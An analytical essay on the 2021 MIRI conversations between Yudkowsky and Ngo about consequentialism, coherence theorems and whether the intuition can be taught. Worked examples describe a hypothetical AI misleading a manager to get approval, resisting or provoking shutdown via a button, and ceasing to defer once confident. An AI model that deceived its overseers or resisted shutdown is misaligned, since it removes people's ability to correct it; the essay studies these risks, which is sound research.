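# Why the 2021 MIRI conversations failed to convey Yudkowsky's intuitions about consequentialism

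## The 2021 conversations and what "consequentialism" meant in them

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written discussions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks that people can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of such systems, hosted them between September and November 2021. They began with a disagreement about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the problem was extremely difficult. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, thought its difficulty could fall anywhere in a broad range, and that evidence from the previous decade pointed towards the easier end.

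Much of their argument depended on the idea of consequentialism. In these conversations the word means choosing actions or plans because of the outcomes they lead to, not the ethical theory that judges acts by their results. A burglar casing a house and a chess program are both consequentialists in this sense. A reader commenting on the first log traced the usage to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which gives the example of a chimpanzee choosing between two keys to transparent boxes. One key starts a chain of five boxes, each holding the key to the next, with food in the last. The other starts a chain of five that doesn't lead to food. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the right key, and the essay treats this as an example of reasoning backwards from a goal to an action.

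### How the chats ran

Yudkowsky and Ngo held text conversations on Discord on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021, each lasting several hours. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, occasionally asking for a paraphrase or suggesting a possible crux, a claim on which someone's view of the main question depends. After each of the first two sessions, Ngo summarized both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording line by line. Soares added his own notes on 12 September.

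Others joined in the following weeks. The Effective Altruism Forum's series page, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, lists among them Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. By then Ngo was at OpenAI.

MIRI published the first log, Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), on its blog on 15 November. It covers the sessions of 5 and 8 September; a separate log covers the 14 September session. According to Rob Bensinger's *2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger edited and posted the series, and Matthew Graves helped with the formatting. The last log, Shah and Yudkowsky's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), is dated 2 March 2022 on MIRI's blog and announces a public question session to close the series.

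The editors lightly edited the logs. They fixed typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, links and figures, moved some messages so that replies followed questions, and removed the names of people who preferred not to be cited. MIRI called the result "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The logs still include a message that Ngo retracted and many details about Yudkowsky's meal times. They also show who objected to which phrase, and when, to the minute.

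In a note of 6 November, Yudkowsky asked people not to report any point in the first log as his main idea, because what he argued in a conversation depended on where the other person had got stuck. Consequentialism was one such point. He told Ngo that he had not talked about it much until people started arguing with it, and Soares said Yudkowsky saw it as closer to an obvious background fact. Yudkowsky also doubted that talking could convey it, and suspected that people would need exercises he had not yet managed to devise.

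### The claim in outline

The claim is that a strong problem-solver is dangerous by default, because hard problems require a search for actions that produce a chosen outcome, and a search general enough to solve them can also be directed at other outcomes.

How hard the problems have to be depends on what people need the AI for. Yudkowsky thought they needed it for a pivotal act, his term for an action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Even if much else went well, he expected a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI, after which too many would have it for all of them to show restraint. Someone would have to use an early AGI to prevent that. His example was to build self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI. He said he did not intend this plan and had picked it to indicate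 the level of power required. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) also starts the argument with the arrival of AGI, after which either the world ends or people use the AI to act.

A less demanding task might not need as capable an AI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if proving one theorem would save the world, he would want everyone to start working on that immediately. He thought an AI might find the proof by memorising many small regularities of mathematics and searching very widely. But he knew of no pivotal act like that.

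He described the tasks he did have in mind as searches over inputs. If *a* is a candidate action, R(*a*) is its result, and S is a function that scores results, then solving the problem means finding an *a* for which S(R(*a*)) is high. The goal can be simple while the action is very complicated, because the world between the action and its result is complicated. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a book of regulations. Reaching the same result using only rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" would take an unmanageable number of them to cover every irregularity in the world. A system that models the world and searches for actions can work out the right one as it goes.

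A system can fit this description without thinking in words about its goals, or thinking at all. Ngo asked whether the consequentialism in a cat lay somewhere between the visual cortex and the motor cortex. Yudkowsky replied that it was in bits and pieces all over the cat. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure slightly adjusts many parts of its brain, and later those parts all happen to point towards catching mice. He also described an imaginary time machine that produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but he considered it at least as dangerous as a superintelligence that loves paperclips. Later, in a comment under the first log on the forum LessWrong, he urged readers to understand the work before trying to understand the engines that do it.

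Soares restated this as a point about plans. Suppose you have a plan for founding a company that will make you rich almost every time someone follows it, whatever competitors do. Such a plan must include ways to notice obstacles and get back on course. It has that property whether it came from an agent with desires, a language model or a time machine, and in Soares's account this is what makes it frightening.

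Ngo distinguished doing consequentialist reasoning from being a consequentialist. He thought an AI that produced plans for hypothetical situations, without trying to bring anything about, would do the reasoning without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky granted that such a system could be somewhat safer, but argued that anyone could give it the actual world as its hypothetical, and it would then be the dangerous kind of planner with no other internal change.

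Yudkowsky used an analogy with cars to explain how the ability to solve one problem carries over to others. It is hard to build a system that drives red cars very well but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small adjustments, would find patterns for red cars that work almost unchanged for blue ones. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of much less similar tasks. Humans evolved abilities for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and those abilities later let them build nuclear reactors, which evolution had never selected for. He called patterns that carry over in this way deep problem-solving patterns and contrasted them with shallow ones, which are memorised regularities that do not carry over. He thought the patterns in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were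 mostly shallow.

A system with deep patterns, trained to design nanosystems, would therefore have most of what it needs to plan against its operators. This claim is about what happens by default, and Yudkowsky objected when Ngo, paraphrasing it on 8 September, said that an AI able to solve such tasks "will need to be able to" search in a very general way. He answered that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future one could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about the first systems that people are likely to stumble on, and the time they would have to find something safer.

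### Coherence and the orange trader

Yudkowsky connected effective planning with coherence, which means that choices fit one consistent set of preferences and don't work against one another. He illustrated incoherence with an example about trading apples and oranges. In the version in Soares's notes, the plan is to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples, and then the 2 apples for 4 oranges.

Suppose the trader starts with ten oranges. It trades five of them for two apples, then trades both apples for four oranges, which leaves it with nine oranges and no apples. It loses one orange each round, so after six rounds it has four, too few for the first trade. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with.

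The fault lies in the exchange rates. Accepting 2 apples for 5 oranges makes sense only if an apple is worth at least 2.5 oranges. Accepting 4 oranges for 2 apples makes sense only if an apple is worth at most 2. No number satisfies both. A trader with one fixed rate, whatever it is, turns down at least one of the offers:

| Value of one apple | Give 5 oranges for 2 apples? | Give 2 apples for 4 oranges? |
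|---|---|---|
| 1.5 oranges | No: the apples are worth 3 | Yes: the apples are worth 3 |
| 2.25 oranges | No: the apples are worth 4.5 | No: the apples are worth 4.5 |
| 3 oranges | Yes: the apples are worth 6 | No: the apples are worth 6 |

With more kinds of fruit, the rates also have to be consistent with each other. If an apple is worth 2 oranges and an orange is worth 3 pears, an apple must be worth 6 pears, or someone can take fruit from the trader through a loop of trades that includes pears. The rates can change with the trader's holdings, since a person with forty apples may care little for another. The trader needs a score for whole baskets of fruit that never falls when it accepts a trade. If the trader prefers more oranges to fewer, a loop that leaves it with one less orange and changes nothing else would lower the score, so the trader will refuse one of the steps.

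Such a score is a utility. Expected utility extends it to choices with uncertain results by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. A plan with an 80% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 20% chance of one worth 0 has an expected utility of 8, so it ranks above a guaranteed 7. In the 14 September session, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how this applies to people. Yudkowsky saw expected utility wherever something gives possible futures different weights in its planning, even if nobody states the numbers. He said that an agent without such weights will have money pumped out of it. He also tried the phrase "navigating a path through time" for listeners who found the technical term an obstacle, though he thought the simpler wording lost something.

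Coherence theorems link consistency conditions of this kind to maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky relied on them heavily, while some of his readers doubted that theorems about idealised choices apply to limited minds. He described the coherence of limited creatures as an imperfect shadow of the mathematical structure, and did not suppose that a real mind calculates expected utilities throughout. For his purposes, a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself was coherent enough.

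The fruit example matters to the larger claim because a plan can defeat itself in the same way the trader does. Soares wrote that if someone forced a large language model of that time to write a detailed plan for saving the world, some of the plan's actions would work directly against others and the plan would fail. In a plan that works, the actions reinforce one another, like the photons in a laser. On his reading of Yudkowsky, a plan manages this exactly to the extent that it is consequentialist. The theorems don't determine what the plan is aimed at. One can infer from a plan's success that it has some target, but not that its makers would have chosen that target.

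### Why deception comes into it

Most effects of an AI's outputs depend on how people respond, so a capable planner has to predict those responses. Suppose an AI needs a manager's approval for its plan, and expects an honest explanation to win approval 60% of the time and a misleading one 90% of the time. If the plan's outcome has a utility of 10 and a refusal has a utility of 0, the honest explanation has an expected utility of 6 and the misleading one has an expected utility of 9. In this calculation, misleading the manager counts the same as any other step that makes the outcome more likely. The AI would choose the honest explanation only if honesty itself had enough utility, or if some other part of the system ruled out the misleading one.

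On 8 September, Ngo accepted that solving a problem and manipulating the people who will carry out the solution are not fundamentally different activities for an AI. But he wondered whether training could make the AI spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on the people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI which designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He also doubted that Ngo's distinction exists inside the machine. For the paperclip time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the bystanders are "just physical outputs that go through time and end up with paperclips".

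Human feedback does not obviously remove the problem, since the AI can end up aiming for the feedback itself. Ngo made this point himself when Yudkowsky asked him to predict a reply, saying that if people train an AI by rating its plans, they may get plans that earn good ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky added that an AI that selects plans to get the human to click "approve" is still searching for a path to an outcome, which is the click.

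The same reasoning applies to attempts to switch the AI off. Soares extended his laser analogy to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. A plan that reaches a distant goal has to overcome disturbances, just as a laser that hits a distant target has to refocus through fog and redirect around mirrors. In this analogy, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its goals is like putting up a mirror. The designers want the plan to overcome every disturbance except these, and misleading the person at the switch is one way to overcome them. Yudkowsky replied that evening that the analogy was good. To him, it conveyed why corrigibility is "moderately strongly contrary to" how a powerful planner works, though others might take it for a separate feature that engineers could add.

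## Yudkowsky's view that the idea must be learned through exercises

Yudkowsky expected people to mistake corrigibility for a separate feature because he had watched them make similar mistakes for years, and he had not found an explanation that stopped them. About an hour into the first session, on 5 September, he and Ngo were discussing whether an AI could be as good as Einstein at science without being nearly as good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky said that Ngo would overestimate how separable the two abilities are until he knew what they had in common. Ngo suggested discussing that in detail, but Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining it to other people. He said he could barely explain to some of them topics he considered shallow, such as how quantum mechanics works or why scientists should use likelihood functions instead of p-values.

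Later that day Ngo offered again to look into Yudkowsky's intuitions about cognition. Yudkowsky said it might take homework exercises to grasp how one structure appears in many places. He had been working with Ajeya Cotra on a way to convey the intuitions behind deep patterns, and had learned how much ground there was to cover. This made him more reluctant to cover it again in a chat. He opened the second session, on 8 September, by explaining why he found the idea so hard to teach.

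### Water, apples and perpetual motion

His first comparison came from the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students at a Brazilian university. As Yudkowsky retold it, the students had learned that light reflected from "a medium with an index" is polarised, but they did not realise that this applied to sunlight coming off the water in front of them. Polarised light vibrates mainly in one direction, and a medium with an index is a material that bends light, such as glass or water. Anyone can see the effect by turning a polarising filter while looking through it at a lake, which makes the glare fade and return.

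Yudkowsky came to use the phrase "Look at the water" for this kind of failure. He used it when Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without pursuing goals, and asked why a planning system couldn't be equally non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs. To Yudkowsky this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome, so a system that picks good plans is picking outcomes. He imagined a listener replying that the plans might not lead to outcomes that score highly on anything. He answered that you might then as well lie on the ground twitching at random, and that if you would prefer another result, you are already ranking outcomes. He admitted to feeling helpless at this point, because he didn't know which exercise would make someone hesitate over the question.

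He also compared consequentialism to the fact that addition is commutative. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and immediately extend it to all other numbers. Another child might have to see two apples and one apple put on a table in both orders, and then might need the same lesson again with banknotes. Yudkowsky remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and to believe that some clever method might really make the answer 7. He thought he had an unusual talent for this kind of generalisation, so other people would need more exercises than he did, and he had little sense of which ones to give them.

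The third comparison was with inventors of perpetual motion machines. You find the flaw in an inventor's design, and he comes back with a more complicated one. Eventually the design is so complicated that he can't follow the refutation, and he concludes that he has succeeded. Someone who understood the conservation of energy would know that the machine had a flaw before finding it. The inventor may have studied thermodynamics, but he thinks it applies only to the idealised engines in the textbook, not to his own machine.

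Yudkowsky thought that refuting proposals one at a time could not convey the general structure of consequentialism. He would explain one case, and the listener would have to extract the general principle and apply it to the next. People failed at both steps, and another refutation only gave them another case. When he explained why one design was consequentialist, they invented a slightly different form of consequentialist thinking and asked whether it was exempt.

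Yudkowsky's own essays had given him the same impression. He had wanted readers to recognise the mathematics of probability whenever someone sees something and changes a belief, much as a physicist recognises thermodynamics in any engine. They mostly learned "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue", because they had seen that repeatedly in his posts. His essay on coherence theorems hadn't worked either. Some readers objected that one such theorem identifies a unique utility function only from infinitely many choices, and so is irrelevant to a creature that makes finitely many. Yudkowsky said he couldn't remember coming close to that mistake himself, so he had no idea how to correct it in others.

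Yudkowsky himself pointed out a weakness in the comparison with perpetual motion. When he and Ngo spoke again on 14 September, he said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would simply tell people that their machine couldn't work, and there would be no debate. About AI, he said only that things looked a certain way and that people should stay alert for a miracle, meaning a development his model did not lead him to expect. A physicist can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings because a very large body of measurements supports the conservation of energy, but no comparable body of measurements rules out a safer kind of planner. Someone who responds to a refutation with a new design may be repeating the inventor's mistake or doing ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky had granted that Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer.

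### The three cases that worked for him

Yudkowsky said that he had needed three examples before he could generalise the idea of optimisation. The first two were human intelligence and biological evolution, and the third was a time-travel story he had written but never published.

In the story's universe, events have to be globally consistent. When a traveller goes back in time, everything that follows must lead to exactly the departure that started it, so he has to go through experiences that will make him push his earlier self into those same experiences. This constrains events in complicated ways. For example, the people who built the time machine die, because if they had lived they would not have let him go back, or would not have kept the loop open for so long. The requirement that the loop close is enough to cause their deaths, even if nobody wants them dead.

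The order of the examples may explain why the third one worked. People have minds and form plans. Evolution has no mind, but it works on living things through many generations of trial and error. The time loop has neither a mind nor trial and error, only a fixed end state and whatever events lead to it.

Yudkowsky tried to give readers this third case directly with the paperclip time machine. He also meant it to stop them from imagining superintelligences with convenient blind spots, as writers often do with fictional characters. If you can see a way to make a thousand paperclips, a superintelligence that wants paperclips will find that way or a better one, so asking what the machine would do gives a lower bound on what the superintelligence could achieve. He granted that the machine is much more powerful, since it could in effect buy a winning ticket in a physically random lottery, which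 a superintelligence couldn't do without rigging the draw.

Yudkowsky said the time machine example didn't work. He thought readers hadn't done the earlier problems and so didn't have the same moment of recognition. When Ngo's summary called the thought experiment "particularly helpful", Yudkowsky changed this to "attempted explanatory". The example's failure fits his view that people learn the idea by working through cases, but it would also be expected if the example left out what his listeners wanted to know. Ngo next asked why, of all the minds that gradient descent might produce, strong general planners should be more common than other systems that score well. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that a search for solutions will often find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it finds a separate solution for each. The time machine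 example doesn't show this, because nobody trains the machine.

### The exercises he could describe

Yudkowsky didn't have a full set of exercises, but he described a few. One was to think about Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations until it became clear how close the planner was to a dangerous one.

The red car can serve as an exercise of the same kind, and Yudkowsky returned to it when Ngo suggested that an AI might solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness. An AI that drives red cars might never need to drive a blue one, even though it could. Likewise, whether an AI needs to model itself to do science is a different question from whether its builders have made something that could easily start to. Yudkowsky added that one could try to align a system so that it can drive blue cars but refuses to.

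The car comparison is clear because everyone knows that paint has nothing to do with driving, but nobody knows whether the difference between proving theorems and outwitting people is just as irrelevant. Ngo thought self-modelling would be hard for an AI to develop by accident, since evolution had built it so deeply into almost every organism. Yudkowsky allowed that a theorem-prover might be much easier to keep harmless than other systems. The car example shows what it would mean for two abilities to have a common core, but one has to examine the abilities to find out whether they do.

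Yudkowsky suggested another set of exercises on 14 September. The pupil takes an agent, perhaps a human, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and works out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would turn down. He thought people should do this a few dozen times. Ngo tried a case on the spot, an agent whose sense of honour makes it pass up money. Yudkowsky said that either the concept of honour can be seen as helping to steer towards some destination, or pressure towards other outcomes wouldn't have produced it. Ngo replied that people often don't see concepts such as the instinct not to kill in this way, although evolution produced them. Yudkowsky called that a defect in people's awareness of their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. He may be right, but a pupil who does several dozen such exercises could also learn to redescribe any behaviour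 as consequentialist.

The exercise he described most fully is about a shutdown button. The pupil tries to invent an agent that lets you press the button but doesn't try to make you press it. A teacher shows how each attempt fails, in the hope that the pupil will eventually notice the pattern.

A simple version of the exercise needs only arithmetic. Suppose an AI assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being shut down. It loses 10 if it is shut down, so it gains from keeping people away from the button whenever that takes little effort. The student might then propose rewarding the AI for being shut down. If the reward is 12, the AI does better by getting someone to press the button, for instance by behaving alarmingly. If the reward is exactly 10, it has no reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown. But it also has no reason to look after the button, and if repairing a broken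 one would lower its utility by 0.1, it will leave the button broken.

Yudkowsky next considered the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal to make the AI uncertain about what people want. Suppose the AI's plan is worth 10 if people would like the result and −10 if they wouldn't, and being switched off is worth 0. The person at the button always stops a bad plan, but also stops a good one by mistake 5% of the time. While the AI is 60% confident in its plan, the expected utility is 2 if it ignores the person and 5.7 if it defers to them, so it leaves the button alone. Once it has learned everything it can about people's wishes and is 99% confident, ignoring the person is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth about 9.4, so it stops deferring. If it has misunderstood what people want, it stops just when they need the button. Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference.

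Anyone can check these sums, which makes this the most convincing of his exercises. But Yudkowsky saw a problem with it too, because the pupil has to work with expected utilities to do the exercise, and can then say that they caused the trouble and that a different kind of agent won't have any. To answer that, the teacher has to show that the same structure makes any agent effective, which is what the exercise was supposed to teach.

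Yudkowsky had seen a roomful of people attempt something like the full exercise at a workshop. He said they spent several days on increasingly complicated designs for a system that would let people shut it down, and every design failed. People outside MIRI sometimes published papers claiming to have solved the problem, but he said MIRI had already considered those solutions and dismissed them because they wouldn't work for powerful agents. He gave the example of a system that learns only from situations it has already been in and can't imagine new ones. If its trainers don't update it on shutdowns, it won't learn to avoid them, but such a system can't plan around a shutdown button anyway. The workshop is some evidence that the problem is hard, but weaker evidence that no design could work, since people often fail for a few days at problems that are later solved.

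### Updating before the lesson

Yudkowsky had a second argument for people who hadn't done the exercises. Even without knowing the structure, he said, they might be able to tell which way learning it would change their minds, and if so they should change their minds now. He said that when he heard some homework would change his view, he would see how that might happen and skip the homework. He complained that many people insist on learning things the hard way and are then surprised by what they learn.

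The principle behind this is sound. If you are sure that honest study would leave you 80% confident of something, you shouldn't be only 30% confident of it today. But this applies only if you have good reason to trust how the study would change your beliefs.

Suppose a listener gives a 30% probability to the claim that an AI good at science will, by default, also be good at planning against people. A course of exercises on the subject convinces 90% of the people who take it if the claim is true, and 10% if it is false. The listener's chance of being convinced is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If the course convinces her, her probability should rise to 0.27/0.34, or 79%. If it doesn't, her probability should fall to about 5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the 30% she started with, so she has no reason to change her estimate until she learns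 whether the course would convince her. If someone she trusts tells her that it would, she can go to 79% straight away, as Yudkowsky recommends.

Now suppose that the course convinces 90% of people whether or not the claim is true. Being convinced would then not be evidence for the claim, and she should stay at 30%. If she thinks the two kinds of course are equally likely, a false claim would convince her half of the time, and her probability should rise only to 44%.

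| Listener's trust that the course tracks truth | Chance of being convinced if the claim is true | Chance of being convinced if it is false | Probability of the claim once she knows she would be convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 44% |
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 30% |

A listener who expects the course to convince them still has to decide how far to trust it. Nobody had taken the course, because Yudkowsky didn't know what the exercises were. He had done his own problems, and he said his essay on coherence had failed because readers hadn't done as many. If that explanation covers everyone who remains unconvinced, then only people who agree with him will count as having finished the course, whether he is right or wrong, and the listener is in the bottom row of the table.

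In a comment under the 14 September log, Ngo argued that nobody should accept a deep theory linking AGI and evolution until its proponent has explained some really compelling aspects of it. Otherwise you would also have to accept other people's deep theories, such as those linking AGI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. A listener who moved towards each theory because its proponent promised to teach it later would end up believing theories that contradict one another.

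Yudkowsky also had a version of the argument that relied less on trusting a teacher. He claimed that ignorance biases people's estimates in one direction. Someone who doesn't know what people proving theorems reuse from chipping handaxes and dealing with other people will think these abilities are more separate than they are. Learning how the abilities work would reveal more connections, he argued, so people should already assume there are more than they can see.

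Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction, since we tend to lump different human abilities together as one thing when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears, or the visual and auditory cortex would be much more likely to assume that any sentient being should both see and hear.

Ngo's reply undermines the argument in its abstract form. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that scientific ability brings dangerous planning ability with it. Learning more about the mechanisms might show that the two abilities share parts, which would move you to 70%, or that they use separate parts, which would move you to 30%. If you think these two results are equally likely, 50% is already the right estimate. To know which bias is stronger, you need to know something about how the abilities work.

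Yudkowsky did offer some evidence, citing GPT-3 in support of his side of an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains. Yudkowsky had replied that humans can design cars even though they have no special cortex for it like the one they have for vision. GPT-3 then generalised more, and with a simpler architecture, than even Yudkowsky had argued for. Ngo accepted this as evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson. But he thought GPT-3 also counted against a close link between reasoning and goals, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing aims of its own.

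### Tacit skill in other fields

People have skills that they can't put into words, so Yudkowsky's claim to have one isn't strange in itself. A strong chess player may reject a move at a glance and struggle to say why. An experienced radiologist may notice a tumour that a student can't see even after someone points to it. Both learned mostly by working through cases, as Yudkowsky thinks people must learn to see consequentialism. But outsiders can judge the chess player's and radiologist's skills without having them. A beginner who doubts the chess player can play the move and see what happens, and a biopsy can show whether the radiologist was right.

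Yudkowsky gave the example of political superforecasters, people who are unusually good at predicting political events. He pointed out that they make well-calibrated predictions about murky subjects, often without a clearly stated theory. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The example shows, as he intended, that people can reason well without a theory that has already passed detailed experimental tests. But we know superforecasters are well calibrated because someone recorded and scored their forecasts.

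Some readers who commented on the log had the same concern. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said he relied heavily on a similar skill, recognising which kinds of theory will carry over to new cases. He thought many people lacked it and apologised for not knowing a quick way to show it to them. He advised taking physics and economics courses and then looking for applications of the ideas that don't resemble the ones in class. A student who does this can check the results, as Feynman's students could have done with the water. Checking whether a future AI will be a dangerous planner is much harder, so practice in physics might develop the skill without showing that Yudkowsky had applied it correctly to AI.

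Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, argued that someone with a good record of reasoning should trust such intuitions, even though a crackpot would say the same. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own, but asked what outside observers should believe when they don't have time to absorb and evaluate the intuitions themselves. He thought they could reasonably ask for evidence that the intuitions track reality. He most wanted successful advance predictions, which became the main subject of dispute in the 14 September session.

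Adam Shimi, who also commented, suggested a different way for outsiders to check Yudkowsky's rejections. He compared Yudkowsky's position with work on P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved "barriers", results which show that whole families of methods can't settle the question. Anyone with a new proof can test it against these barriers without needing the intuition of the people who found them. Such a barrier would also answer the perpetual motion inventors, because it would cover designs nobody has thought of yet. Shimi wanted Yudkowsky to make the models behind his rejections explicit so that others could test them, though he accepted that this might be very hard.

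Others have since written exercises for alignment. One task in *Alignment research exercises*, a list Ngo compiled, is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem. In that method an AI learns what a person wants while working with them, so the task is close to the second step of Yudkowsky's shutdown exercise. It could teach someone a great deal about the method's weaknesses, but the wording assumes that the method fails, so a pupil who thinks it works has to dispute the question.

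Vivek Hebbar wrote another set of exercises, which people had to answer when they applied to work with him and Soares. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* explains that these are basically research questions, and that MIRI offered prizes because good answers would be valuable as research. The post praises the exercises for making people notice their confusions and come up with their own ideas. They are much closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for than another essay would be, but applicants have no simple way to check their answers, whereas the child adding 3 to 5 can count apples.

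## Ngo's view that a deep theory should make advance predictions

Ngo wanted advance predictions because he thought one of Yudkowsky's earlier powerful ideas had turned out to matter less than Yudkowsky expected. Their 14 September conversation began with that idea, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky had stressed it in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance. AI then advanced a great deal through deep learning, the training of large neural networks, without redesigning itself. Ngo suspected that something similar could happen with consequentialism.

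### The comparison with recursive self-improvement

Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but they disagreed about how much other factors would shape the years before anyone built one. Ngo complained that the 2008 arguments relied too much on a powerful abstraction and didn't account enough for how such abstractions get messier when applied to the real world.

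Yudkowsky replied that knowing the world is messy tells you very little unless you can say which way the mess will push. Ngo thought it would push away from the abstraction. Yudkowsky then gave the example of founders who look forward to the challenge of serving a million users but fail because they can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Their ideas about serving a million users may have been correct, but the company failed for another reason. He said that in 2008 he had concentrated on his strongest argument against Hanson and overlooked a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that people could make progress by running a learning algorithm on 10,000 TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks.

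He thought this left the argument about self-improvement intact, because he had offered it to explain how AGI would go much further once it was capable enough, not how AI would reach human level. He still believed that a sufficiently smart AGI would rapidly improve itself if people lost control of it.

Ngo at first found the distinction mainly semantic, but Yudkowsky insisted that a wrong argument about the right subject and a correct argument about the wrong subject are different mistakes. Ngo answered that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that "nothing else will break this abstraction or render it much less relevant". In 2008 that assumption was false, so the argument was incorrect as a forecast. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such assumptions out loud.

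Ngo concluded from this that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism lead to extinction only if nothing else intervenes. In his view, expecting another surprising revolution in AI would make it harder to believe that nothing will, even if nobody can say in advance what the revolution will be. Someone who is 90% sure that consequentialist AI would be disastrous if it came first, and 60% sure that nothing else will change the situation before then, should be only 54% sure of a disaster by that route.

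The other 46% includes some bad outcomes, however. After 2008, AI unexpectedly advanced quickly by a different route, which counted against Hanson's side of the debate. Ngo's argument is therefore a reason to be less confident in a particular path to catastrophe, but it reveals little about the paths that might replace it. The argument is stronger against consequentialism than it was against self-improvement, because Yudkowsky infers the danger from how an AI solves hard problems, and he would need a new argument if people found another way to solve them first.

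Yudkowsky said he had already allowed for this when he told people to stay alert for a miracle. He thought it reasonable to suspect another revolution before AGI, but compared counting on one with particular benefits to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. Ngo had taken "miracle" to mean an event of negligible probability. Yudkowsky wouldn't give a number, but he put the chance of a miracle saving us at less than 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo was then much less sure how much they disagreed about AI cognition. Yudkowsky thought they still disagreed, because his model ruled out something that was possible under Ngo's.

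Ngo returned to the objection in a podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan and Ngo, 2022). He said that MIRI's way of reasoning about idealised minds was like designing a train by thinking about what happens as it approaches the speed of light. He also pointed out that people have long bred dogs, and that although this selection in a stylised sense rewards a dog for taking over the world, it hasn't given dogs that ambition. Ngo hoped that training might likewise leave AIs without the motives that would score best in theory, even if they were significantly more intelligent than people. The example is weaker than it looks, because a dog couldn't take over the world even if it wanted to. Ngo still took the abstraction seriously, and thought many machine-learning researchers made the opposite mistake by proposing methods that only shift the pressure towards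 bad goals elsewhere.

### The request for successful predictions

After a break on 14 September, Ngo asked what predictive successes expected utility theory had, and suggested that economics might supply some. Yudkowsky said that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence, because evolution had shaped people to run around the savanna and they also went to the moon. Ngo replied that he was asking for predictions that someone had made with the theory and that had come true, not for evidence in general.

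Yudkowsky said this doesn't happen often, because people have usually already made a shallower prediction that covers the same result. He imagined an evolutionary psychologist telling a sceptic that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. The sceptic says he doesn't enjoy dressing up for dates. When the psychologist explains that she means orgasms, he objects that this is common sense, not an advance prediction. Yudkowsky thought the sceptic was failing to imagine the alternatives. If evolution had not shaped our minds, organisms might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

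Ngo agreed that most of a theory's predictions won't be new. But he noted that people have derived novel predictions from the theory of evolution, and he thought expected utility theory should yield them too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can observe that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer to get what they want by routes that will probably work. He also said that if a regulation stops someone from making money, that person will look for a way around it.

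Ngo objected that any theory can fit what we already know. Yudkowsky said this is true only when a fallible person derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly. People easily overestimate how much the known data supports a theory that fits it well, and Ngo thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Many people had also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and it was hard to identify them without asking them to predict something.

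Yudkowsky asked Ngo what prediction he expected such a simple theory to make that no other theory could. Ngo didn't name one, but said that deep theories tend to give insight in unexpected areas and that he was unsure whether expected utility was deep or shallow. Yudkowsky replied that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo found it more striking, given so few examples, that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

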